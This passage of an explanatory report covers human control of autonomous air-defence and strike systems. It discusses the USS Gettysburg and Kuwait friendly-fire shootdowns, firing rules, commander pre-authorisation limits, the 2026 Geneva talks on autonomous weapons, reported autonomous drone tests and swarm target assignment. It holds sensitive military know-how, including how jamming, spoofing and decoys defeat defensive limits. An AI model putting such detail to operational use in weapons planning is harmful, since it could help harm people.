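The ship and the carrier group also had little practice working together. Air Force Times quotes a strike group official who would have liked a joint training voyage of more than two days, because the crews never had time to find out what didn't work and try something else. Defense-Aerospace reports that returning jets had quickly filled the air picture while other tracks needed attention.

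Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard, and almost five minutes passed before the officer in charge of the watch gave the order to stop.

Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong on the information available to him and "neither responsible nor prudent". The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials considered all four of the deployment's accidents preventable despite the pressure of combat. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to training, cohesion and a lack of backup, and does not mention the broken equipment. The investigation itself gives the equipment much more weight. Better teamwork alone seems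 unlikely to have been enough, though a crew that had worked with the carrier for longer might well have asked whether all its aircraft were really back on board.

The Navy removed the captain from command in January 2025. It also found that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million fixing faults in the Aegis combat system and had started 15 training initiatives, officials told TWZ. They said the software repairs were still under way. In TWZ's report, they did not mention a new warning to tell a crew when IFF has failed, which would have been the most useful fix that night.

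### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Fifteen months later, Kuwaiti air defences "mistakenly shot down" three American F-15E fighters during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The incident happened at 7.03 am on 2 March in Kuwait (11.03 pm on 1 March in Washington). All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and the cause was under investigation.

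All more specific details come from the press. Rogoway (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report in which three people familiar with the initial findings said one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. Rogoway could not confirm this but found it plausible. One F-15E fell with its tail fins missing, and every crew survived, which fits small missiles fired from behind better than large ones fired from the ground. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes a later video as consistent with that explanation.

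According to a source in The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S. Jets* (2026), the Kuwaitis were already on edge after the drone strike at Port Shuaiba when their radar detected jets flying towards them. Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026) calls that strike, which came the previous morning, the deadliest attack on American troops in the war. If the source is right, missing one attacker may have made the later misidentification more likely, because defenders who have just let an attacker through have strong reason to fire on weaker evidence.

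Iranian pilots have offered another explanation. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reports that they claimed on state television to have flown two F-5 fighters into the area to attack an American camp, and said their intrusion caused the confusion. CENTCOM's mention of Iranian aircraft is consistent with this, but the pilots hid their faces and Iran has an obvious interest in promoting the story.

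No final findings on the F-15 shootdown appear to be public. An October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still relies on CENTCOM's report from March. Kuwait's military mentioned "joint technical measures" after the shootdown but didn't describe them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The loss of an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December may be another case of friendly fire. Its cause was still under investigation when Arab News' *Iran's military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash* reported Iran's claim that another F-16 had shot it down.

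New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* asks whether the crew or software receiving the jets' IFF signals failed to recognise them. It also argues that the fog of war is a poor excuse for air forces with billion-dollar technology. The question is a good one, but the public evidence does not answer it, and no official source connects the incident with AI. The Gettysburg also weakens the point about money, since even an expensive ship's crew can fail to identify friendly aircraft when the IFF display is broken.

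All three jets were lost, whatever the cause. Three similar aircraft arriving together can look like a raid, and a mistake about the group then applies to every aircraft in it. The same mistake can happen at the airfield when an operator approves a group of tracks.

### What each remedy costs

A return corridor is a strip of air that friendly aircraft use to come home, with a set route, height, speed and opening time. Inside it, the defence either holds fire or requires approval for each engagement. Aircraft don't need a working radio to use the corridor, so it protects those whose transponders have failed, but not those that are damaged, lost or too short of fuel to follow the route. A corridor might not have saved the jets near the Gettysburg, because the cruiser's crew thought no friendly aircraft were left to use it.

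Attackers can also fly through a corridor. If the airfield opens one to the west for five minutes at each of six daily returns, it is open for about 2% of the day, and a raid timed at random will seldom find it open. But an enemy who watches the runway can send the drones in behind a returning aircraft. If the defence holds fire in the corridor, all 30 drones get through. If it requires individual approval there, at least 13 more get through than if all 20 interceptors had launched and hit.

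**Several independent signs.** The airfield could require a second sign of hostility before firing. In the Iraqi traffic example, adding a second sign that is as accurate as the classifier and completely independent of it cuts false alarms from 41 to 0.04, while the expected number of missed missiles rises only from 0.09 to 0.18. But if the second sign is also wrong in one in ten of the classifier's false alarms, about four false alarms remain, a hundred times as many as with full independence. Most of the benefit therefore depends on independence, which is the hardest property for a supplier to prove.

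If every sign must agree before the airfield can fire, each added sign makes it miss more attackers. Suppose each of three independent signs flags 95% of attackers and 1% of friends. If all three must agree, the airfield can fire at about 26 of the 30 drones. If any two are enough, it can fire at nearly all of them, and it misflags about three friends in 10,000, compared with 100 for one sign alone. The two-out-of-three rule also still works when a sensor breaks, provided the remaining two agree.

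With only 20 interceptors, the airfield is no worse defended with 26 eligible targets than with 30, unless the excluded four are heading for the barracks. The main drawback is the delay. If the second sign takes 10 s to arrive, the window shrinks from 57.5 s to 47.5 s and the operator can make five reviews instead of seven. With detection at 2.5 km the window was only 7.5 s, so a 10 s wait would prevent the defence from firing at all.

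One correct encrypted reply from an aircraft should be enough to block a shot, even if its path and speed look hostile. An unencrypted signal should not block a shot by itself, because attackers would broadcast one.

**Refusing to fire when identification is degraded** would have suited the Gettysburg, where IFF and Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks. At the airfield, a complete refusal would let through up to 20 drones that the interceptors could have stopped, and falling back to individual approval would let through at least 13. Firing at everything flagged would put about one of the three friendly aircraft in an interceptor's path. Most commanders would fire if those aircraft were cargo drones, but they should not if one is a helicopter with eight people aboard and the barracks are empty.

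If a weapon is barred from firing when its identification friend or foe (IFF) system is not working, an attacker who can jam IFF will do so just before a raid. The fallback therefore has to use evidence that does not depend on the same radio, such as a camera or a telephone call to the tower.

Sending friendly aircraft away may have fewer drawbacks than any of these measures. An aircraft with enough fuel can wait 50 km out while the airfield defends itself. Waiting uses fuel and delays the aircraft, but it doesn't cause the defence to miss attackers, and it reduces the number of friendly aircraft that a fault could wrongly flag from three to none. It requires warning time and a working radio, so the airfield should agree on a waiting area with pilots before takeoff.

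### Matching the firing mode to the traffic

The same software can be safe at three in the morning with the airfield closed and unsafe at noon with a helicopter on approach. The firing mode should therefore depend on who else is flying and on whether the identification equipment has passed a recent test. For a raid too large to review drone by drone, the airfield might use these rules:

| | No friendly or civilian aircraft nearby | Friendly or civilian aircraft nearby |
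|---|---|---|
| Identification working | Group approval, or pre-authorisation if the window is too short | Group approval that leaves out every known friend |
| Identification faulty or untested | Group approval, after the tower confirms that the air is clear | Individual approval, with a camera view of each target |

The option in the bottom right-hand box lets most of a large raid through, so a commander may decide to accept the risk to friendly aircraft instead. The commander should make that decision deliberately and be recorded as the person who made it. Friendly aircraft shouldn't be put at risk because nobody noticed that the IFF set had stopped working.

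Knowing which aircraft are nearby is harder than testing the equipment. It requires a running count of aircraft out and back, which the tower updates at every take-off and landing, and a check with civil air traffic control. The console should not offer the "no aircraft nearby" modes until the count shows that every aircraft has returned. If a controller forgets to log a landing, the airfield stays in a slower mode than it needs and may lose a hangar as a result. Forgetting that an aircraft is still out is worse, so the software should never assume that an aircraft has landed just because it has disappeared from the radar.

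## Setting limits on what, where and when the system may fire

When the operator has too little time to approve a shot, the only human control over it is the set of limits the commander wrote down beforehand. The six that matter most cover the kind of target, the area, the height, the time, the number of engagements and the presence of people on the ground. The numbers for the airfield are again illustrative, and the account of how each limit might fail there is based on reasoning, not test results.

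### Kind of target

"Unmanned aircraft only" is a weak limit, because the software has to infer whether an aircraft has a pilot. A limit on something the system can measure is harder to get wrong. The commander might restrict fire to aircraft that measure less than 4 m across on camera. At 2 km, a drone with a 2.5 m wingspan is about 69 pixels wide in the airfield camera's image, and a light aeroplane with an 11 m wingspan is about 300. If the radar put the aeroplane at half its true distance, the software would still hold fire, because it would calculate a span of 5.5 m.

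The measurement fails if the camera is pointing at the wrong object. It might also fail with a helicopter flying straight at the camera, because the body is less than 3 m wide and the software may not detect the spinning blades. An attacker who packs a light aeroplane with explosives gets past the limit unless the operator has time to approve that shot individually.

Restricting fire to objects in the air also keeps the interceptors away from people. An interceptor that can chase a drone could probably dive on the drone's launch team in a nearby field, and the order should rule that out. The American exception for local defence has a similar restriction.

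### Area and height

An area limit needs two boundaries, one for where a strike may happen and one for where the interceptor may fly. Before launch, software on the ground checks the target's track against the strike boundary. In flight, the interceptor's autopilot checks its own position, usually from satellite navigation, against a stored map of the flight boundary. The flight boundary needs a margin because the interceptor keeps moving outward while it turns. At 80 m/s, it travels about 220 m further out during a hard turn at three times the force of gravity, plus 80 m if its software takes a second to react. If it has to turn back at 2 km, it may reach 2.3 km.

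Wreckage can land beyond the point of interception. Ignoring air resistance, pieces take almost 8 s to fall from 300 m. In that time, pieces of a drone flying at 50 m/s travel about 390 m towards the airfield, and pieces of the interceptor travel about 630 m away from it. A strike 2 km from the airfield could therefore drop debris 2.6 km from it. The boundary has to keep both the interceptor and the debris away from houses.

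Limits on where the system may fire can fail without warning if the map is out of date. If a farmer has opened a campsite since the survey, an interceptor fired within the permitted area could still scatter debris over the tents. Someone who knows the area should take a few minutes to check the map before each authorisation.

Jamming is easier to notice than spoofing, because the autopilot loses its satellite signal and has to estimate its position from speed and heading. A 10 m/s crosswind that it cannot measure would carry it 250 m sideways during a 25 s flight. Spoofing, which feeds the interceptor false satellite signals, is worse because the interceptor calculates a wrong position and carries on normally. The airfield can help by also tracking the interceptor on radar and ordering it home if the two positions don't match.

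However, if every interceptor turns back when it loses navigation, an attacker can disable the defence with a jammer. A flight timer is a useful backstop because it needs neither a map nor a satellite. An interceptor whose motor stops after 30 s cannot fly much beyond 2.4 km, even if its position estimate is wrong. But the timer also prevents it from launching early and waiting near the 1 km line for a decision.

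A height limit mainly protects aircraft passing overhead. It does little for landing aircraft, because an aircraft on a normal 3° approach is below 300 m for the last 5.7 km. Measured height can also be wrong. An error of 1° in the radar's vertical angle changes the measured height by 87 m at a range of 5 km, and a pressure altimeter with the wrong setting can easily be 100 m out. The order should specify whether the limit is measured from the runway, the ground or sea level.

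Attackers can exploit the ceiling too. A drone that dives vertically, as the one at Port Shuaiba reportedly did, could stay above a 300 m ceiling until it is inside the keep-out range.

### Time and number

A time limit stops an authorisation from outlasting the facts the commander based it on. If unannounced friendly flights arrive once every 12 hours on average, the chance of at least one arriving is 15% during a two-hour authorisation and 63% during a 12-hour one.

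A time limit can fail because someone enters the wrong time zone. Suppose the commander authorises fire from 02.00 to 04.00 local time, which is three hours ahead of GMT, and someone enters the same figures into a system that runs on GMT. The permission then starts at 05.00 local time and may still be in force when the morning's flights begin. Renewal can also become a habit. A commander who signs the same form every two hours without looking at the flight list has in effect given permanent permission. The order also has to cover interceptors that are already in the air when the permission expires. They should carry the expiry time on board, because the airfield may not be able to reach them.

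A cap on engagements limits how many times the system can repeat an error. The order must specify whether the cap counts launches or targets, because if the defence sends two interceptors at each drone, 12 launches may cover only six targets. Interceptors that keep a shared count by radio can lose it when someone jams the link. If the system has 20 launch boxes, the simplest way to enforce a cap of 12 launches is to lock eight of them. In a raid of 30 drones, at least 18 would then get through, compared with at least 10 if all the boxes were available. An enemy can also use up the cap with cheap decoys.

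### People on the ground

A rule against firing when civilians are at risk is the hardest limit to put into software, because maps show buildings but not people, and a camera tracking a drone points at the sky. The airfield has to rely mostly on advance arrangements, such as closing the road under the area where wreckage may fall, and on someone in the tower who can order the system to hold fire when a bus appears.

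The Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia shows why a limit on targets cannot replace a limit on firing near people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that operators had programmed the drone to destroy a petrol station's propane tanks, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) attributes the three deaths to debris after the drone hit a wall. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage concluded that AI made the final choice of target. If they are right, limiting the drone's targets to the tanks did not prevent the deaths.

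Limiting when a defensive system may fire, or where or at what, can protect people in one place but endanger people in another. A commander who forbids the system to fire over a road with one car on it may be accepting a hit on a barracks with forty people inside.

### A written authorisation

Suppose the hill hides low-flying drones until they are 2.5 km away. The night is clear, the airfield is closed, its IFF equipment has passed its test and the nearest houses to the east are 3.5 km away. The commander signs this pre-authorisation.

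| Limit | Order (illustrative) | If the system cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Aircraft under 4 m across on camera, with no encrypted IFF reply | Ask the operator |
| Area | Strikes 1 to 2 km from the centre, eastern half only | Motor stops after 30 s |
| Height | Below 300 m above the runway | Ask the operator |
| Time | 02.00 to 04.00 local time, strikes included | Do not launch |
| Number | 12 launches, with eight boxes locked | Stop until the commander signs again |
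| People | Eastern road closed, all the airfield's aircraft back | Do not launch |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one because, without it, the supplier will choose what happens when a sensor fails. When the system detects a drone at 2.5 km, the operator has no time for a review, so "ask the operator" has the same effect as holding fire. An automatic shot can still work, because the drone is 2 km away when the track forms and an interceptor that launches immediately meets it at about 1.2 km.

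At 02.20 a light aeroplane from another base approaches from the east with two people aboard. An electrical fault has disabled its radio and transponder. It is not on the flight list, it does not answer the IFF query, and it is flying straight towards the runway at about 55 m/s, so almost every means of identification points to an attacker. The system still cannot fire, because the aeroplane is 11 m across, which is too large for a permitted target.

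Half an hour later a neighbouring unit's surveillance drone arrives from the same direction. Its home strip is under attack, so its crew have diverted it. It is 3 m across, carries no military transponder and is flying at 150 m. It meets every condition in the order, so an interceptor destroys it.

The drone looks like an attacker by every measure in the order, so any limits tight enough to save it would also have protected attackers. The crew could have saved it by telephoning the tower when they diverted it, because the tower could then have ordered a hold. The commander may well accept the loss of an occasional drone. But a pre-authorisation should include the telephone number that neighbouring units must ring before they send anything towards the airfield, and someone must be available to answer it at any hour.

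### The same limits in attack

The airfield's staff know the ground, can close its roads, and fire only at objects flying towards them. Two tests reported in 2026 involved drones that searched for their targets in an attack, and attackers mostly lack these advantages.

The first took place in Sweden in January, but the press did not report it until September. The drone was a loitering munition, a weapon that searches an area before it strikes. BAE Systems Bofors made it, and it ran software from the startup Scaleout. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, it detected several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. The drone needed no radio contact, but a pilot stood by as a failsafe.

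It is unclear what kept the drone inside its limits. The headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) mentions a "human-drawn map", but the article refers only to parameters that people set, which could be a boundary on a map or a list of vehicle types. Tom's Hardware uses much the same wording. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* describes onboard logic that selects targets according to "mission requirements", which could also mean either. BAE's release does not mention the strike, so the account rests largely on the company that sells the software. Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of how often the drone picks the wrong vehicle or what it does at the edge of its area, and one successful demonstration with a pilot on standby cannot establish either.

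The second test was a real attack in 2024, when Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to a part of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what their supplier, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, called "Terminator mode". He described the attack to New Scientist in June 2026 at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). According to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to full autonomy to search a set area and destroy whatever their recognition software found. Operators could not see the video or intervene.

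The evidence for the attack is thin. No video of it exists, and the toll of "a couple of soldiers, one truck" comes from what piloted drones saw afterwards. The only named source, Kokhanovskyy, sells the technology. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes of at least two dead combatants, but that figure also comes from the New Scientist report. Even if the reported toll is correct, it accounts for all ten drones only if several struck the same targets. The rest may have found nothing, crashed or hit something the piloted drones did not see. Nobody has published evidence that all ten stayed inside the area.

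This test clearly had two of the six limits, one on area and one on number, since only ten drones flew. It had no useful limit on the kind of target. The laws of war protect medics and wounded or surrendering soldiers, but no public account describes any way for the drones to recognise them. Planners may have been confident that no civilians remained at that part of the front, but once the drones had switched over, nobody could act on new information. Controllers in the airfield's tower, by contrast, can hold the next launch.

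Ukraine's rules would normally have prevented such an attack. The defence ministry bars full autonomy in the final stage of a strike, and Kokhanovskyy said this was why nobody has used the mode on a large scale, Glavcom reports. An officer not involved in the test said his unit always keeps an operator in the loop. But Kokhanovskyy also said officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban.

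### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed limits like these for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts works by consensus, so one country can block a text that all the others support. The group had nevertheless agreed by 2023 that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's summary, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023).

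The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, had a fuller list, covering types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. The airfield's order is similar but also covers height and people on the ground. Agreement on the draft was provisional, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states joined the consensus. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report for delegates the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it defines lethal autonomous weapons and states that humanitarian law applies to them. It also requires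 control and human judgement to ensure that their use complies with the law, and users must be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. Other measures cover risk reduction and responsibility.

His summary did not mention limits on target, area, time or number. At the same meeting, Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The December list is a useful checklist for the airfield, but it is not safe to cite as what states agreed. The agreed wording is in the adopted report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

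Countries also disagree about what the words on control require. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood them to set no new legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and not to demand constant direct human control. On that reading, a pre-authorised airfield could comply with nobody at the console if the commander's conditions were good enough. Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees a gap here, because the report covers control before and during use, but once someone jams a drone's radio link, the only human control left is what people entered before launch.

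The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. A News reports that it gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. They are to recommend its legal form in 2028, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Disputes over procedure kept the conference from reviewing how well countries apply existing rules.

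### Should the limits be binding?

The Red Cross (ICRC) argues for binding rules because whoever switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Humanitarian law requires that person to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, all of which are difficult if nobody can predict or limit the weapon's effects. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest, according to A News. The ICRC regretted that the conference "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

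The United States has resisted new obligations. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which campaigns on disarmament, reports that the American delegation refused to accept the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A News lists the United States and Russia among the military powers that reportedly opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules.

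Opponents of a new treaty argue that the law already applies to every weapon, autonomous or not. They say a commander who launches a drone without knowing enough to protect civilians breaks existing rules, and that a new treaty would add more paperwork than protection. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that such weapons could reduce civilian harm. The American delegation had earlier argued that automation can be a way of carrying out human judgement, which also applies to the airfield. Its commander must already take feasible precautions, and the six limits are one way to do so.

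But existing law does not require a commander to set an expiry time, a boundary or a cap. Each military judges for itself, usually in secret, which precautions are "feasible". Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that criminal liability depends on intent behind a specific attack, so a commander who chose only an area or a type of target is unlikely to face prosecution for an unforeseen death. Ukraine's ban on full autonomy went further than the law requires, but the government that made it can relax it in the middle of a war. This is probably the best practical argument for a treaty, though a treaty would also depend on states enforcing it against their own forces.

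Defensive systems give the United States less reason to object to the ICRC's proposed limits than one might expect. The airfield's system fires at objects, over familiar ground, for two hours at a time, so most of those limits would not restrict it. A ban on weapons that target people would have made the Bakhmut attack illegal.

In a working paper for the experts' final session, the ICRC (2026) recommended restricting the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning objects such as tanks that are military however they are used. A purpose-built attack drone clearly qualifies. But a shop-bought quadcopter with a grenade taped to it is a civilian product used as a weapon, and a strict reading might forbid the airfield to shoot it down automatically. If that wording reaches a treaty, its drafters should add that an aircraft carrying a weapon counts as military, though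 the airfield's cameras would then have to detect the grenade.

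## Coordinating many robots without repeating one error

The commander's order sets how many interceptors may launch and where they may strike, but not which drone each one pursues. If the airfield's twenty interceptors share information, they can divide up the targets much faster than a person could. But if a wrong label reaches all twenty, several may pursue friendly aircraft, with no conflicting data in the swarm to expose the error.

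### Loops inside loops

A swarm runs several nested sense-decide-act loops at once. In the airfield example, whose numbers are again illustrative, each interceptor corrects its steering 50 times a second and flies 1.6 m between corrections. The group recalculates which interceptor should take which attacker every 2 s, and each interceptor flies 160 m between recalculations. People set the rules for both loops and change them over minutes or hours.

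In *Hierarchical Observe-Orient-Decide-Act Enabled UAV Swarms in Uncertain Environments*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a similar structure for drone swarms in general. Each group of drones reacts at once to what it senses, a regional layer combines reports from several groups, and a top layer plans the whole mission and sends its decisions back down. They simulated 15 drones looking for moving targets in a square 100 m across and averaged the results of 10,000 runs. The three-layer version found targets faster and more often than versions with one or two layers, because each drone could use what the others had seen. The drones only searched, so the result doesn't show that layers make interception safer. False reports also pass through the top layer to every drone, just as true ones do.

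The steering loop can correct an error after a fiftieth of a second, and the loop that divides up the targets can correct one after 2 s. Neither corrects a wrong identity, because both take the identity as given. Doubling the steering rate would cut the distance between corrections from 1.6 m to 0.8 m, which might turn a few near misses into hits. If the target is a misidentified friendly aircraft, faster steering only makes hitting it more likely.

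### Who may call an object hostile

For that reason, only the outermost loop should be able to change an object from unknown to hostile. At the airfield, that means the operator, or ground software that has checked the object against a commander's pre-authorisation. An interceptor may report that its camera shows a propeller and a 2.5 m wingspan, but it should not be able to change the object's identity. The track should record who or what made the change and when, and an interceptor should reject any order to attack a track without that entry.

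Interceptors can be given much more freedom to call off an attack than to start one. If an interceptor's camera shows a cockpit, it should break off, and every other interceptor assigned to that track should hold until the operator has looked. A faulty camera would then prevent some valid shots, so the console should show which interceptor triggered the hold and how often it has done so.

A label can also pass to the wrong object. If a helicopter crosses an attacker's path, the radar may mix up their echoes and the helicopter may be labeled "hostile". When two tracks come too close together for the radar to separate, both should go back to "unknown" until each is identified again. In a raid of 30 drones flying close together, this would reset labels constantly, so the rule can exempt pairs in which both tracks were already labeled hostile, because swapping two attackers does no harm.

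A Ukrainian interceptor shows how this authority can slip to the innermost loop. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a system, tested in combat in the Kharkiv region, that automates 95% of the work of stopping Shahed drones. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones start autonomous Russian Shahed interceptions* dates the announcement to 8 June 2026. The operator chooses the target and gives the order, and the interceptor then flies there, identifies the enemy drone by itself and attacks. The other 5% evidently includes the choice of target, so the percentage is a poor measure of how much control the operator has.

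The interceptor's own identification step also needs a limit. The operator approved one track, but the interceptor attacks whatever its camera picks out at the end of the flight. If the last reported position is 2 s old, an attacker flying at 50 m/s should be within about 100 m of it. An interceptor that finds something 300 m from that position should report it and not attack, even if it looks like a Shahed.

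### Three ways to divide the targets

With central assignment, a computer on the ground gives each interceptor its target. With leader-based assignment, one of the interceptors does this for the rest. With distributed assignment, each interceptor chooses its own target using messages from its neighbours, often by bidding in a kind of auction for the attackers it can reach soonest.

The delays in the table assume that each message takes 0.2 s.

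| Method | Delay (illustrative) | If links fail | What the operator can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0.4 s, to the ground and back | If the ground station fails, nobody gets a new target | One list, held where the operator sits |
| Leader-based | 0.4 s, plus 3 s to replace a lost leader | The group carries on, but may split under two leaders | One list, held on an aircraft that may be destroyed |
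| Distributed | 0.2 s per exchange if all are in range of each other, 3.8 s along a chain of 20 | Each group still in contact carries on | The outcome, perhaps in several versions |

An auction may need several exchanges before the robots agree, so the delays for distributed coordination are minimums. Still, delay is a weak reason to prefer any of the three. Attackers fly 190 m in 3.8 s. That matters little when the operator has 57.5 s to decide, but it could determine the outcome when attackers are detected at 2.5 km.

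Lost links matter more. Suppose jamming splits the 20 interceptors into two groups of 10, out of contact with each other. Each group ranks the 30 attackers by urgency and takes the top 10. If both use the same ranking, they take the same 10, leaving 20 attackers without an interceptor instead of 10. Even with no radio contact at all, 20 interceptors choosing at random would cover about 15 attackers on average. The remedy is to agree on a fallback before launch, for example that interceptors from the northern boxes take the northern half of the raid whenever they lose contact with the rest.

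Replacing the leader can also be a defence. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) describes earlier research on swarms that changed radio frequency and switched leaders to stay ahead of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a network with traffic to block it. An operator who wants to check or change the list of targets then has to know which aircraft currently holds it.

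Some jobs need hardly any communication. *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (2026) presents a method for surrounding a ground vehicle with drones that have no satellite positioning and cannot communicate with each other. The swarm adjusts the size and rotation of its ring to the vehicle's estimated speed. Each drone only has to keep its place in the ring, which is much easier than agreeing on which drone takes which of 30 targets.

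Central assignment is probably best for the airfield. Its interceptors stay within a few kilometres of the ground antenna, and the operator can see which attackers have no interceptor assigned and switch an interceptor from defending an empty hangar to defending the barracks. If the ground station fails, the fallback by halves takes over. A convoy in hilly country, where the ground antenna often loses contact, has more reason to use a distributed method, even though its operator would be less informed.

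### How much the division matters

*Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), a technical report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, compares ways of dividing targets at speeds close to the airfield's. In simulation, 10 to 16 interceptors flying at 70 to 80 m/s defended several sites against 8 to 12 attackers that flew at 45 to 55 m/s and made sudden turns at random moments. The simplest rule, which sent each interceptor after the nearest attacker, stopped 80.2% of the attackers but stopped all of them in only 14.6% of the runs.

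A second method gave a reward for covering every attacker. Each interceptor's contribution to the total is:

**value = 0.1^(number already assigned to that attacker) − 0.25 × distance / greatest distance**

The first interceptor sent to an attacker adds 1 point minus a distance penalty of at most 0.25, so it always adds at least 0.75 points. A second interceptor adds at most 0.1. The program therefore sends one interceptor to every attacker, however far away, before it sends a second to any of them. This raised the proportion of runs in which every attacker was stopped to 94.6%.

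Allen then replaced the guidance with a method from game theory, in which each side plans for the other's best reply. The figure rose again, to 96.8%, a gain of about 11 runs in 500. The improvement is probably real, since the runs were paired and Allen puts the probability at 99.9%, but it is much smaller than the 80 points gained by spreading the interceptors out. Anyone specifying such a system on a limited budget should therefore pay for better assignment before better guidance.

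The success rates are almost certainly higher than a real defence would achieve. Because the simulation moved in one-second steps, Allen counted an interception at a generous distance when an interceptor closed slowly from behind, about 75 m at typical speeds. The coordinator knew every aircraft's position perfectly and never lost a link, the attackers did not react to the interceptors, and there were no friendly aircraft to misidentify. These simplifications applied to all three methods, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than any single figure.

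Allen also always used at least as many interceptors as attackers. With 20 interceptors against 30 drones, the same formula would assign one interceptor to each of 20 drones and none to the other ten. Because Allen gave every attacker the same reward, distance would determine which ten were left, so the airfield would have to assign larger rewards to the drones it most wanted to stop. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* explores this kind of prioritization with a simulated central program that ranks threats. In the simulation, damage depends on the zone a drone hits, and observations can be wrong.

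When targets are reassigned every 2 s, an interceptor halfway between two attackers may get a different one each time the ranking changes slightly, and reach neither. Pandey and Muniraj weigh how soon each attacker will break through and how uncertain its track is, and they limit reassignment so that this switching cannot disrupt the defence. The airfield could allow a change only if it makes the interception at least 3 s earlier, or if the original target is already gone.

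### Two interceptors for one attacker

Even a good assignment program sends two interceptors to one drone if its list shows two drones. Suppose a camera reports an attacker's current position and the radar reports its position from 2 s ago, 100 m away. If the software merges only reports within 60 m of each other, it opens a second track for the same drone and wastes an interceptor. Raising the limit to 150 m avoids this, but then two drones flying 80 m apart become one track, and one of them gets through.

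Time stamps solve most of this by letting the software move the old radar position forward along the attacker's course before comparing it with the new one. The attacker may have turned, but even a 1 g turn shifts it only about 20 m sideways in 2 s. The merging distance can then be about 30 m plus the sensor error. All the clocks must agree, though, because a one-second clock error misplaces the drone by 50 m.

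Two interceptors chasing the same drone may also hit each other. If they approach it from opposite sides, they close at 160 m/s. To pass at a comfortable distance, each might move 10 m sideways, which takes 0.8 s in a hard turn at three times the force of gravity. With another 0.2 s to react, they have to begin responding when they are about 165 m apart. A small camera may not pick out another interceptor head-on at that distance, so the interceptors have to rely on rules and radio communication to stay apart.

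The simplest rule gives each interceptor its own height until the last few hundred metres. Twenty bands 15 m apart would use up nearly all the air below the commander's 300 m ceiling, so interceptors whose paths never cross should share a band. Entering the wrong air pressure for the whole group is one of the few shared errors that do no harm, because every interceptor then flies too high or too low by the same amount and the gaps between them stay the same.

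The bands end where the attack begins, so a second rule lets only one interceptor at a time into the space around a target. The others wait outside, and the next one enters only if the one before it misses. Waiting delays each new attempt by some seconds, so the last interceptor may be too late.

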